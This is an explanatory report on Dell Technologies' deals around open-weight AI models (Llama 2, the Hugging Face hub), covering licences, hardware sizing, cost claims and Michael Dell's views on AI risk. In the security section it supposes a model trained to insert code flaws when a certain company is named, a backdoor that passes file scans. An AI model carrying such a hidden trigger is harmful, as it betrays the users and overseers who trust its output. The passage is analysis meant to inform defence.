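# Michael Dell and open AI models: Llama, Hugging Face and the AI Alliance

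## Running Llama 2 on a company's own servers: the 2023 agreement with Meta

Michael Dell is the founder and chief executive of Dell Technologies, an American company that sells personal computers, servers, storage and networking equipment. He started it in 1984, and it is now one of the main suppliers of the machines that run AI models. For the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, Dell (2026) reported revenue of $54.9 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier. AI servers brought in $22.0 billion of that, and the company had a backlog of AI orders worth $132.3 billion.

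Dell makes its money from selling machines, so it depends on other companies for AI models that customers will want to run on them. To help provide such models, between October 2023 and May 2024 it agreed with Meta to help customers run Meta's Llama 2 models, joined a group called the AI Alliance, and opened a catalogue of models with the company Hugging Face.

All three concern "open" models, though people in the industry use the word "open" loosely. A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training it on text. The developer of a closed model keeps those numbers secret or locked. Customers use the model on the developer's terms, usually by sending text over the internet and paying for each token (a word or piece of a word) sent or received. Anyone may download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, subject to a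 licence. "Open-source AI" is a stricter term for a model that comes with the freedom and the materials to study, change and share it, though companies often apply the term to any open-weight model.

Inference is running a trained model to get answers. Fine-tuning is training that model further on new data to change how it behaves. A customer can do either in a public cloud or on-premises, meaning on machines it controls.

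### Llama 2 and its licence

Meta released Llama 2 as a download in July 2023, so anyone who wanted to use it had to find a machine to run it on. Companies that used GPT-4 that year had no reason to buy a server for it, because OpenAI did not release the model's weights. Meta had already trained Llama 2. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the training took 3.3 million hours on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. Running the trained model takes between one and eight GPUs.

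Llama 2 was also good enough to justify the work of running it. The largest version nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on two tests, scoring 68.9 against 70.0 on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, and 56.8 against 57.1 on school mathematics problems. It was much weaker than GPT-3.5 at writing code, and GPT-4 was far ahead of both, with 86.4 on MMLU. A company that chose Llama 2 in late 2023 therefore gave up some quality to get a model it could run on its own servers.

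Dell's press release called Llama 2 open-source, but the licence does not support that description. Although Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* gives users a free, worldwide right to use, copy, modify and redistribute the model, and lets them own their modifications, it describes the model as "proprietary" and attaches conditions. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release had to ask for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. Fortune (2023) called this a move to lock out rivals. The clause counts users only as of June 2023, so it applies to a short, fixed list of very large companies, and few of Dell's customers can have been on it.

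Other conditions affect more of Dell's customers. Nobody may use Llama 2 or its output to improve a different language model. A bank could use training examples generated with Llama 2 to fine-tune Llama 2, but not a model from one of Meta's competitors. The licence also includes an acceptable-use policy that prohibits military uses and the operation of critical infrastructure, transport technology or heavy machinery. An electricity company could presumably use Llama 2 to draft letters to its customers, but not to help run the grid.

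The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected on these grounds in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*. Its definition bars licences from discriminating against persons or groups (point 5) or fields of endeavour (point 6). The user threshold breaks the first rule and the acceptable-use policy breaks the second, so Llama 2 is an open-weight model rather than an open-source one. The Initiative did not object to Meta's wish to hold back competitors, only to its calling the licence open source. It reached the same verdict on the Llama 3 licences in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*.

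### What Dell and Meta agreed

On 31 October 2023, Dell (2023) announced that it was working with Meta to make Llama 2 easy to deploy on premises. The announcement included no price, term or contract. The main element was the Dell Validated Design for Generative AI, a combination of servers, software and services that Dell had tested together and now tested with Llama 2. It came with instructions for installing and configuring the models. Dell also added Llama 2 to its sizing tools, which calculate how much hardware a customer needs for a given job.

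Dell and the chip maker NVIDIA had published a first version of the design in July 2023, before the agreement. Dell's *Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2024), the March 2024 version of the design guide, describes the parts. One or more GPU servers hold the model in memory, and three smaller servers manage the cluster. NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server receives each request and passes it to TensorRT-LLM, the software that runs the model on the GPUs. Kubernetes, a common system for managing programs across many machines, starts these programs and keeps them running.

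To check the installation, Dell's engineers loaded the largest Llama 2 chat model across four GPUs and asked it for the capital of Texas. They also had it classify 700 phrases as polite or impolite, and it scored about 93% on precision and recall. Customers can tell from these tests that the system works, but they learn very little about whether the model can do their own work. The same guide covers Mistral 7B, a French model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has none of Llama 2's restrictions on who may use the model or for what.

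Dell also tested fine-tuning, according to its blog post accompanying the announcement. Its engineers used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked examples, and two methods that need less computing power, LoRA and p-tuning, which leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of new ones.

Neither the press release nor the blog post mentions exclusive rights. The Llama 2 licence is non-exclusive, so a rival server maker could have tested and documented the same models without any such agreement. Dell wrote that its goal was to be the "preferred on-premises infrastructure provider" for Llama 2, but that goal wasn't binding on anyone. The companies also announced no joint work on models, and Meta had finished Llama 2 three months earlier. Meta and Dell kept the same roles when Meta released Code Llama 70B, a version for programming. In Dell's *Empowering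 Developers with Meta Code Llama 70B Model*, Ihab Tarazi, a Dell chief technology officer, described a model that Meta had built and that Dell was testing on its servers.

The press release quotes only Jeff Boudreau, then Dell's chief AI officer, who said the two companies were "making open-source GenAI more accessible to all customers". It does not mention Michael Dell, so while it is good evidence of what his company wanted to sell, it doesn't show why he favoured open models.

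### How much hardware the models need

Llama 2 comes in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The first step in estimating how much memory each model needs is to multiply its number of parameters by the bytes per parameter. At the usual 16 bits, or 2 bytes, the three models need about 14, 26 and 140 GB. This estimate is fairly accurate in practice. Dell's *Download the Llama 2 Model* reports that the smallest used 14.08 GiB, or 15.1 GB, on a single GPU. The excess is working memory, and Lenovo Press, the technical publisher of a rival server maker, advises adding 20% for it.

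NVIDIA's H100, the GPU at the centre of Dell's design, has 80 GB of memory. The 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits is too big for one H100, but it fits easily on Dell's PowerEdge XE9680, a server with eight H100s and 640 GB in total. The other option is quantization, which means storing each parameter in fewer bits. At 8 bits the model shrinks to 70 GB and at 4 bits to 35 GB, but it loses some accuracy. Dell's *How to Run Quantized AI Models on Precision Workstations* compares quantization to JPEG compression, where a little does no visible harm and too much makes the picture illegible.

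Each conversation then takes memory of its own. A language model writes one token at a time and looks back over all the earlier ones as it does so. To avoid redoing the same work at every step, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each token at each of its layers. The space this takes is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

Singh, a Dell researcher, calculates in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) that the key-value cache for Llama 3 70B takes 327,680 bytes per token at 16 bits. That model has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128. Llama 2 70B has the same dimensions, and Touvron and colleagues confirm the 8 heads and give its maximum conversation length as 4,096 tokens. At that length, the cache takes 1.34 GB.

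That figure is low because the 70-billion-parameter model shares each set of keys and values among eight of its 64 attention heads. Without sharing, the same conversation would take 10.7 GB. Meta did not use this technique in the 13-billion-parameter model, so it needs about 3.4 GB per full conversation, two and a half times as much as the 70-billion-parameter model.

The table combines the two steps for Llama 2 70B. The last column is an upper limit because it leaves no room for working memory.

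| Precision | Weights | Hardware | Memory left | Full-length conversations at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 140 GB | Two H100s (160 GB) | 20 GB | 14 |
| 8 bits | 70 GB | Two H100s (160 GB) | 90 GB | 67 |
| 4 bits | 35 GB | One H100 (80 GB) | 45 GB | 33 |
| 16 bits | 140 GB | XE9680 (640 GB) | 500 GB | 372 |

With Lenovo's 20% allowance, the model needs 168 GB at 16 bits, so the setup in the first row does not have enough memory. Dell's own tests agree with the next two rows, since the 8-bit version needed two H100s and a 4-bit version ran on one. The number of chips needed depends on how much memory each has. Dell later ran the 70-billion-parameter model on a single AMD MI300X, which has 192 GB.

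Dell's first advice called for more GPUs. It gave the requirement as one for the smallest model, two for the middle one and eight for the largest, according to insideHPC (2023). Meta also used eight GPUs to host its largest models, for speed. But speed does not rise in proportion to the number of GPUs. In Dell's tests of the 8-bit version, two H100s produced 2,116 tokens a second and eight produced 3,795, so four times the hardware gave 1.8 times the output. A customer with an XE9680 does better to run several models on it. One of the guide's worked examples puts one 70-billion-parameter model, one 13-billion and two 7-billion on a single machine.

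A customer can also save memory by choosing a smaller model, but the answers will be noticeably worse. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 45.3 on MMLU, against 68.9 for the largest. In an example from Dell's blog post, staff asked the smallest model for the capital of Texas, and its output named Austin and then stated that Texas does not have a capital.

### Whether owning the hardware pays

In the blog post, Dell argues that public clouds bring security problems, doubts about who controls the data, and unpredictable costs. It says that running Llama 2 on a customer's own servers would offer "better value over time with predictable costs", complete control of data, and compliance with regulations.

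The strongest argument for running Llama 2 on a company's own servers concerns data. A hospital that runs the model in its own data centre does not have to send patient records to an AI developer. But the hardware cannot guarantee compliance, because the location of data is only one of many regulatory questions. The customer remains responsible for the rest. Meta supplies Llama 2 "as is", without warranty, and its licence makes users responsible for deciding whether their use is appropriate.

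On-premises costs are predictable mainly because the customer pays most of them upfront. Whether they are lower depends on how much the customer uses the hardware. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) compared the price of GPUs plus electricity with the price of buying the same number of tokens from a closed model's developer. The time to break even ranged from 0.3 months for a small model compared with an expensive service to 69 months for a very large model compared with a cheap one.

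Their figures for Llama 3.3 70B, a later model of the same size as the largest Llama 2, show that the time to break even depends on how heavily the model is used. They put it on one $15,000 GPU, which produces about 120 million tokens a month if it runs at full capacity during office hours. The same tokens from GPT-5 would have cost about $850 a month at 2025 prices, and the electricity costs about $11, so the GPU pays for itself in just under 18 months. If it ran at full capacity day and night, it would pay for itself in four to five months. If the company has only a tenth of the office-hours work for it, the GPT-5 bill drops to $85 a month and breaking even takes about 15 years, which is longer than any server lasts.

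Pan and colleagues recommend small models to firms that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month and tell them to expect to break even within three months, but they base that estimate on a $2,000 graphics card producing roughly ten times as many tokens. With one of the recommended models, a firm that used 10 million tokens a month would take more than two years to break even compared with using GPT-5.

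Several of their other assumptions also favour owning. They count the GPUs but not the rest of the server, the staff or maintenance. They also assume that the model writes twice as much as it reads, and developers charge far more for the text it writes. If it reads twice as much as it writes, as a system that answers questions about long documents might, the 18 months become about 30. Llama 3.3 70B also scored lower than GPT-5 on their four benchmarks, averaging about 57% compared with about 85%.

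So the cost claim holds only for a company with heavy, steady work for its servers. Pan and colleagues reach a similar view of the largest models, for which they expect privacy, independence from a supplier and legal requirements to matter more than cost.

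## The Dell Enterprise Hub: how open models reach Dell's customers

Dell's work with Meta covered one family of models, but a second agreement two weeks later let it offer many. On 14 November 2023 Dell (2023) announced that it would build a portal with Hugging Face, whose website is the main place where developers publish open models. Anyone can upload or download models there. Hugging Face also writes widely used open-source software for running and training models.

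A company with a Dell server could already download a model from Hugging Face in 2023, but it took longer to work out which software versions, settings and number of GPUs would run it well. Under the agreement, the two companies would supply scripts and containers prepared for Dell's servers and storage. A container packages a program with everything it needs, so that it runs the same way on any suitable machine. The press release gave no price or term and did not mention exclusive rights. It quoted Jeff Boudreau again, not Michael Dell.

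The portal opened on 21 May 2024 as the Dell Enterprise Hub. Dell's introductory post, *Making AI Easy* (2024), described the company as "a preferred on-premises infrastructure provider" for Hugging Face. ITPro's *Dell Technologies expands AI ecosystem with Microsoft, Hugging Face support* called Dell "Hugging Face's preferred infrastructure provider", which is a stronger claim because Dell's wording allows for other preferred providers.

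### One deployment from start to finish

Suppose a law firm wants to run Beam 1.0, a model with 501 billion parameters from the American developer Reflection. It can start by filtering the catalogue by the Dell machines it owns, as Dell Enterprise Hub's *Documentation* describes. Beam comes in two versions. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take about 1,000 GB, too much for a server with eight H100s and 640 GB of memory, so the hub offers that version only for newer NVIDIA chips with more memory. At 4 bits, the weights take about 250 GB, and the hub offers that version for four H100s, which have 320 GB between them.

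Beam uses only 23 billion of its parameters for each token. Most large open models now have this design, called mixture of experts. It saves computation but not much memory, because the server must keep all the parameters loaded.

The firm then picks one of three configurations, which Dell calls Balanced, High Concurrency and Long Context. The memory left after loading the model's weights can hold many short conversations or a few long ones, so Long Context suits a firm that wants to feed in whole contracts.

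Next the hub generates a launch command, which the firm's engineer runs on the server. The command fetches the container, which holds the software that runs the model. In 2024 the containers included the model as well, but Dell has since separated the two. The firm can change the model and keep a container it has already tested, or copy the weights in advance to a machine that never connects to the internet. Once everything is on the server, the model needs no outside connection, so prompts and answers can stay in the building.

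The hub also has containers for fine-tuning a model on the firm's own documents, and the firm can import a compatible model that it fine-tuned elsewhere. In its launch notice, Dell Enterprise Hub (2024) promised to turn "weeks of engineering work into minutes". That is plausible for installation, but it leaves out the work of testing how well the model reads contracts.

A running model only answers requests from other programs, so the firm's lawyers also need an application. Dell's *Simplifying AI Deployment* describes a catalogue of applications that the hub added in May 2025. A customer installs each one with a single command in Helm, a tool that deploys programs on a Kubernetes cluster. The first two were Open WebUI, a chat page, and AnythingLLM, which lets staff ask questions about their own files. AnythingLLM searches the files for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, a method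 called retrieval-augmented generation, so the model doesn't need retraining.

At the same time, Dell introduced a command-line tool, now called dell-ai, for engineers who would rather not use the website. It lists models, writes the launch command and checks that the customer's hardware and software are suitable. According to Dell Enterprise Hub's *Updates*, version 1.1.0 of September 2026 also connects to AI assistants. An assistant can search the catalogue and write the configuration. It can also install and manage the models if the customer turns on the deployment tools.

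### How the catalogue changed

The hub opened with Meta's Llama 3 as its leading example, alongside models from the French company Mistral. The table shows some of the models it has featured since.

| Period | Models | Developers' countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Llama 3, Mistral models | US, France |
| 2025 | Llama 4, Gemma 3, gpt-oss, DeepSeek R1 | US (three), China (one) |
| May 2026 | Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM 5.1, MiniMax M2.7 | China (all five) |
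| August 2026 | Qwen3.8 Flash Next, GLM 5.3 Flash | China (both) |
| Autumn 2026 | Muse Spark Open, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, Beam 1.0, EmbeddingGemma 2, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Mistral Large 4 | US (four), China (one), France (one) |

In 2025 Dell was still close to Meta, which let it test Llama 4 before release. Arthur Lewis, who runs Dell's infrastructure business, wrote in *Accelerating AI Innovation* that the hub was the only Hugging Face partner platform to host Llama 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss on the days they came out. OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

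The May 2026 models were much larger than Llama 2. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, so even at 4 bits the DeepSeek model's weights take about 800 GB. Dell promoted all five models for a server with eight NVIDIA B300 chips, which have 288 GB of memory each. A company that needed only two H100s for the largest Llama 2 now needs a far more expensive machine to run the best open models, which suits Dell because it sells servers.

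Dell lists four of the five models under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. MiniMax M2.7 has a non-commercial licence, yet Dell recommends it for "professional office automation" and "enterprise productivity workflows". A business would presumably need MiniMax's permission for either use. Dell calls all five models open-source, as it did Llama 2, so customers still have to read each licence.

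### Meta after Llama

Meta released Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, in April 2026 but kept its weights closed. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, though Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised that open models would follow. The first, Muse Glimmer, came in August and was small enough to run on a laptop. Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay with it, arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. He also presented American open models as an answer to Chinese ones.

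On 15 October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a much larger model with 816 billion parameters, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Its licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, but not all, use the model for free. Meta has kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports Meta's Alexandr Wang as saying that the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance.

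Meta is releasing open models again, but Dell can no longer count on getting Meta's best one. The effect on Dell has been small. Meta had not yet opened any Muse model when Dell expanded the hub in May, so Dell used models from other developers, then added Muse Spark Open in the autumn. Dell still needs someone, as Chinese developers did in May, to keep releasing strong open models, but it doesn't have to be Meta.

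Open weights also do not lock customers into buying from Dell. In its announcement, Meta promoted Muse Spark Open as a model that runs on two Apple desktop computers and did not mention Dell.

Dell has said little about the Chinese models. The May post introducing the five names their developers but not their country. The closest thing to a comment came from Caitlin Gordon, a Dell vice president. Fierce Network's *Dell builds a sovereign AI stack for the on-prem era* reported her view that companies should have a domestically sourced model that no foreign government or company controls. The article presented Reflection as the American option. Gordon did not criticise the Chinese models, and Dell continued to add them.

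Some customers have to consider a model's country of origin. On the day it published Kitson's article, TechCentral.ie also reported that US federal agencies may no longer use DeepSeek. A customer who runs a Chinese model on-premises doesn't need to send data to China, but the developer could still have trained the model to behave badly in some situations.

### What the security checks cover

The hub has several layers of security, which Dell Enterprise Hub sets out in its documentation.

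- Hugging Face scans model files for malware and for unsafe "pickle" files. Pickle is a Python format for saving data, and a pickle file can contain instructions that the computer carries out on opening it. An attacker could use one to steal data from anyone who loads the model.
- Amazon Inspector, an automated scanner, checks the containers every day for newly discovered vulnerabilities.
- Hugging Face signs each container cryptographically and publishes a checksum, a long number calculated from the container's contents. If anyone alters the container, the customer's own calculation will give a different number.
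- Customers use access tokens, which work like passwords. A Dell white paper warns them to keep these hidden, because an attacker who found one could modify their files.

These measures protect the software supply chain, meaning every step between the people who make the software and the customer who runs it. They are useful because a company takes a risk when it downloads a model from a stranger, but they cannot detect bad behaviour that a model learned in training. If a developer trained a coding model to insert a security flaw whenever the prompt mentioned a certain company, the model would still pass every check, because its weights would be ordinary numbers in a safe file, inside a genuine container with the right checksum.

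The hub's documentation defines model security as including "potential malicious functional behavior" but describes only the file scans. Dell's *Scaling AI Securely* covers model security in more detail, but it also describes no test of how a model behaves in use. The companies test containers for functionality and performance. Dell also publishes benchmark scores for many models, but a high score in mathematics or programming is not evidence that a model is safe.

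Developers do some behavioural testing before release. Dell noted that the gpt-oss models had been through safety reviews and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and evaluated it against Meta's own framework for severe risks. The hub's customers therefore rely on each developer's tests, which vary.

Dell also offers tools for limiting harm, which the customer has to set up. The hub includes Laya, a model that can screen content for other systems, and Dell supports NVIDIA's OpenShell, which confines AI agents to a restricted environment. Dell provides its scan results "as-is" and leaves each organisation responsible for its own security.

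### Closed models on Dell's machines

Dell does not limit its on-premises business to open models. At its conference in May 2026, it promoted Google's Gemini, OpenAI's Codex and SpaceXAI's Grok alongside the new open models. It had already agreed to offer North, a platform for AI agents from the Canadian company Cohere. The four arrangements differ in how much runs on the customer's premises.

Dell (2026) announced that it would offer Gemini 3 Flash through Google Distributed Cloud, Google's system for running its cloud services in other companies' data centres. The system uses confidential computing, which encrypts the model and the data even while the chips are working on them, so Google can put Gemini on a customer's server without handing over readable weights. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* says the customer buys one licence per server instead of paying by the token. Tech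 Edition's *Dell and NVIDIA build out on-premises stack for enterprise AI agents* reported that the version with Gemini 3 was still a preview in May.

North also runs on Dell's servers. Dell sells it as a complete package with optional storage and networking. North can use data stored on-premises and in public clouds.

Dell offered customers a choice between running Grok entirely on-premises and splitting the work with a cloud. Dell's summary of the conference described Grok as available, but Tech Edition wrote that SpaceXAI "will" bring its latest models to Dell's machines.

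The Codex agreement is much weaker. OpenAI said that Codex, its programming agent, "will connect with" the Dell AI Data Platform, where customers store and organise their data. The companies will only "explore" a connection to the Dell AI Factory, Dell's range of AI hardware and software. Dell (2026) went further in its conference summary, writing that the two companies were building "an on-premises solution". In its own statement, OpenAI describes giving Codex access to on-premises data but does not commit to putting its model on-premises. Until it does, it is safer for customers to assume that the model stays with OpenAI.

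Gemini and North weaken one of the main arguments for open models, that a company needs them to keep its data in-house. Open-weight models still have other advantages, because a customer can inspect them, fine-tune them freely, move them to another maker's server and keep them even if the developer loses interest. But Dell sells a server either way, and it has said it wants to move past the debate between open and proprietary models.

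### The claim of 87% lower spending

Dell, which argues that on-premises models cost less, estimated in 2025 that they could save up to 62% compared with the public cloud. In May 2026 Dell (2026) claimed that customers could spend up to 87% less over two years with Dell Deskside Agentic AI, a range of workstations for running AI agents, than with cloud APIs, through which developers sell access to their models by the token.

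The figure comes from *The Economics of Agentic AI* (Lewis and Shrout, 2026), an analysis by the research firm Signal65. Dell and NVIDIA supplied the hardware prices and performance data, and Shrout, Signal65's president, also praised the product in Dell's press release. So it is a vendor's figure, but the analysis gives enough detail to check it.

Lewis and Shrout consider a workstation that costs about $135,000, or $138,000 with two years of electricity. It runs Nemotron 3 Super, an open model from NVIDIA with 120 billion parameters. They assume it works 24 hours a day, 260 days a year, at 80% of its capacity, or 224 tokens a second. That is enough for about 59 coding agents, each reading 21 million tokens a day and writing 330,000.

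The cloud estimate uses average prices of $5.54 per million tokens read and $28.97 per million written. It also includes a 40% discount on the total and the assumption that 65% of the text an agent reads is repeated and costs a tenth as much. Each agent then costs about $35 a day, or $18,000 over two years. For 59 agents, the cloud cost is $1.06 million, and $138,000 is 87% less.

The arithmetic is right, but here too the saving depends on keeping the hardware busy. If the agents worked eight hours a day, the cloud bill would fall to about $353,000 and the saving to 61%. With only 13% of the assumed work, the two options would cost the same. Lewis and Shrout's own results also vary widely. The same workstation saved 56% on simple office tasks, and a smaller one saved 28%.

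The assumed cloud prices matter just as much. Lewis and Shrout do not name the cloud models or show that Nemotron does the work as well as they do. A customer satisfied with Nemotron might also be satisfied with a cheap open model in the cloud. The workstation would lose its advantage if cloud prices were 13% of those assumed, or about $0.72 per million tokens read and $3.77 per million written.

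Signal65's *The Economics of Agentic AI* (2026), a later report that Dell and NVIDIA commissioned, partly answers this objection by comparing Dell's machines with open models on Amazon's cloud as well as with leading closed ones. Against the open models, workstations saved up to 90% and data-centre servers up to 68%. Dell's hardware was cheaper in every case Signal65 modelled, but in one the saving was only 8%, so a customer in that position who gave the machine 8% less work than assumed would save nothing.

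## What Michael Dell has said about open models and AI risk

Neither the Llama 2 nor the Hugging Face press release quoted Michael Dell, but he has given his views in interviews and keynotes. Between 2023 and 2026 he talked often about running AI close to a company's data and occasionally about the dangers of AI. He said little about open models, and mostly in passing.

### His reasons, and whether they favour open models

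On 9 January 2024, Toni Sacconaghi, an analyst at the investment research firm Bernstein, interviewed Michael Dell for an audience of investors. Sacconaghi asked whether models might become so small and efficient that companies would need fewer servers to run them. In the transcript that Dell (2024) published, Michael Dell agreed that there would be "enormous innovation in the models themselves" and gave "the proliferation of open source" as an early sign of it. He expected "models of all shapes and sizes", including refined models and distilled ones, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones.

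This is a reason to favour open models for their openness. Once a developer releases the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can shrink the model or retrain it for a narrow job, within the limits of the licence. The developer of a closed model can also make versions in several sizes, but others need its help to do so.

Dell was arguing that demand for servers would grow even if models shrank, because people would use them constantly. He gave the example of Tesla, whose cars all run inference whenever they move. He mentioned open source only as one cause of the variety he expected, and was not making a case for open models.

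Dell has argued far more often that AI will move to the data. Sacconaghi told him that the chief information officers in Bernstein's surveys expected the vast majority of AI to run in the cloud. Dell answered that companies were finding it very hard to move all their data and wanted to keep some of it in-house, so they would rather "bring AI to your data than data to your AI". He still expected them to use the cloud. He said some customers keep their data in a rented facility with fast links to all the public clouds, so they can use several services without copying it for each one.

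He returned to the idea in his keynote of 19 May 2025. According to Investing.com's transcript, *Dell at Dell Technologies World 2025* (2025), he predicted that "AI will follow the data, not the other way around" and that cost, performance and security would keep much of the data on-premises. In about October 2025 he told theCUBE, a video channel about the technology industry, that "the intelligence is going to go where the data is", even into robots and other small devices. One practical reason, he had told Bernstein, is that a car travelling at 80 miles an hour cannot wait for an answer over a mobile network.

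These points support running models locally, whether the models are open or closed. A car maker can put a closed model in its cars, and a company can now run Google's Gemini on a Dell server without seeing its weights. These points were a stronger argument for open models in January 2024, when a company could use GPT-4 only through somebody else's cloud.

Events since then fit his forecast fairly well. In May 2025 he said the Dell AI Factory had more than 3,000 customers, and Dell (2026) reported 5,000 a year later. *Dell’s latest reinvention is here* (Sonnenfeld, Tian and Henriques, 2026) described an on-premises AI boom that the markets had missed. But Dell's customer count does not show the share of all AI that runs on-premises, which the surveys covered.

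In 2024 he also gave trust as a reason. He said in McKinsey Quarterly's *Direct from Michael Dell* that companies guard their most valuable data and have worked out that it is "not a great idea" to give it to a provider that might train its own models on it or sell to their competitors. Any local model removes that worry, as long as it sends nothing back to its developer.

His remarks on sovereign AI, AI that a country runs on infrastructure and data it controls, come closer to a case for open models. Asked about sovereign AI systems, he told Goldman (2024), in *Michael Dell says adoption of AI PCs is ‘definitely delayed’*, that the 49 largest economies after the United States "all need one". He said they want an AI with their own culture, language and beliefs, and don't want their data to "go off somewhere else" or their AI "to be trained by something from California".

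A government needs only a local model to keep data in the country. It has to be able to retrain a model to give it the country's language and beliefs, and open weights make that much cheaper than training one from scratch. The objection to California also applies to some open models. A country that fine-tunes Llama still starts from a model trained by Meta, a Californian company. A government that takes the objection seriously would choose a model from elsewhere, such as one from Mistral in France, or train its own, whose weights it could keep secret.

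Only his argument about innovation is mainly about openness. His argument about sovereignty is partly about openness, and his arguments about data apply equally to any model a customer can run locally.

### Open and closed models side by side

Michael Dell usually names both open and closed models when he lists what his company supports. On 21 May 2024, the day the Dell Enterprise Hub opened, he described "the broad ecosystem, from open and closed" (SiliconANGLE, *CEO Michael Dell on leading the AI revolution*, 2024). In the 2025 theCUBE interview, he spoke of a "broad range of open and closed models". In May 2026, he told theCUBE (2026) that his company was bringing together "the frontier models, the open models, the specialized models".

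In these remarks Dell doesn't call open models better, safer or more deserving of support. He may have expressed a preference elsewhere, but he passed up some easy chances to do so. At the 2025 keynote, a JPMorgan Chase executive told him on stage that the bank used "a constellation of models, both foundational and open", and Dell replied by talking about the bank's data. The same day he told the hosts of Futurum Group's *Inventing the Future* (2025) that people could debate which models would win, but AI would need data and computing power either way.

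Michael Dell also uses the word "open" for hardware, which can be misleading. In a Bloomberg interview in March 2026, he praised the "open, scalable systems" that Dell builds for American national laboratories. He was talking about supercomputers, not about whether developers should release their models' weights.

Jeff Clarke, Dell's chief operating officer, has been much plainer. In Dell's *Day 2 Keynote Transcript* (2024), he said that "most enterprises will not train their own large language models" but would use open-source ones "like Llama three, Mistral, and others". Michael Dell talked the same day about an ecosystem of open and closed models.

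Clarke said companies would do this by taking a small open model, combining it with their own data through fine-tuning or retrieval-augmented generation, quantizing it, and continuing to supply it with fresh data. Quantizing a model requires its weights, and fine-tuning it requires either the weights or the developer's help. So Clarke's plan depends on open models in a way that Michael Dell's talk of moving AI to the data does not.

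Even so, Clarke was making a forecast about customers, not arguing that open models are better for society. His forecast is not evidence of what Michael Dell believes.

The settings of these interviews may partly explain Michael Dell's reticence. SiliconANGLE, which owns theCUBE, discloses that theCUBE is a paid media partner for Dell Technologies' annual conference, though it says the company has no editorial control. Interviewers from Bernstein, McKinsey, Futurum Group and, in 2026, theCUBE asked him about demand, productivity and leadership, but none asked whether he preferred open models or thought releasing weights was dangerous.

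### AI risk, from 2023 to 2026

Michael Dell has favoured some regulation of AI since at least May 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *Michael Dell talks up the power of AI* (2023) covers an interview in which he said "There will be regulation" and that he wanted to "put the guardrails in place". The article also reports, in its own words and without details, that he suggested there may need to be limits on who can get the most powerful computing equipment, which his company sells.

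In the Bernstein interview eight months later, Sacconaghi asked Dell whether he worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. "I worry about it a little bit, but not too much", Dell replied. He said people have always imagined terrible things that a new technology might do and then taken action to prevent them, and gave the ozone layer as an example. He also compared AI to fire and the wheel, tools that people can use for good or bad. He said a tool does not wake up and decide which to be, and that "it's what we ask it to do."

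The ozone layer is a poor argument for worrying only a little about AI. That disaster was averted because scientists worried a great deal and persuaded governments to agree in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the layer. If countermeasures keep people safe, the comparison supports strong countermeasures for AI.

The comparison with tools has a different weakness, which is apparent in Dell's own answer. He said that people must make sure AI "doesn't go crazy" and turn the world into paper clips, a reference to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, an AI told to make paper clips uses up everything it can reach to make more. The AI has no wish to do harm, but it does what people asked in a way they did not foresee. An AI that does only "what we ask it to do" can therefore still do harm.

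Dell stays calm about AI risk even though he expects AI to become very capable. MeriTalk reported that, in a policy address at the National Press Club in Washington, he predicted AI "will out-do humans in every cognitive task".

He put the danger more strongly in his opening speech at the company's conference in Las Vegas on 20 May 2024 (Dell, *Monday Keynote*, 2024). "Everyone is going to have access to this technology", he said, and "in the wrong hands, it's a powerful threat" (Moore, *All that came before was really a pregame show*, 2024). He wanted developers to train AI within the limits of people's morality, beliefs and laws. He also asked governments for "AI-first" investment and for agile regulation that emphasises innovation (Dell, *After 40 Years, Another Revolution*).

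This is the closest he comes to connecting risk with openness, because open weights are one way to give everyone access, though a free chatbot that runs on a closed model is another. He did not say that developers should hold weights back, and his company opened its catalogue of open models the next day.

When McKinsey's interviewer asked him later that year how governments should regulate generative AI, he sympathised with regulators because their rules might look silly within 12 to 18 months. He still thought there "need to be some guardrails and regs". He acknowledged that his answer might sound like a cop-out, but said society should decide what those rules should be because "the technology companies can't answer these questions".

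To explain, he described a computer leaving Dell's factory. Its buyer might use it to cure cancer or to do something bad, and he said that what one person could do "on a digital scale is scary". But he argued that "the defining element is the person", so the laws that already stop people from doing bad things should apply to AI too.

This argument fits computers better than AI models. Dell does not decide what a customer writes on a laptop, but a model's developer trains it to help with some requests and refuse others. Michael Dell had recognised this in May, when he talked about how AI should be trained. Existing laws also work mostly by punishing people afterwards, which is little help if the harm is very large or nobody can find the culprit.

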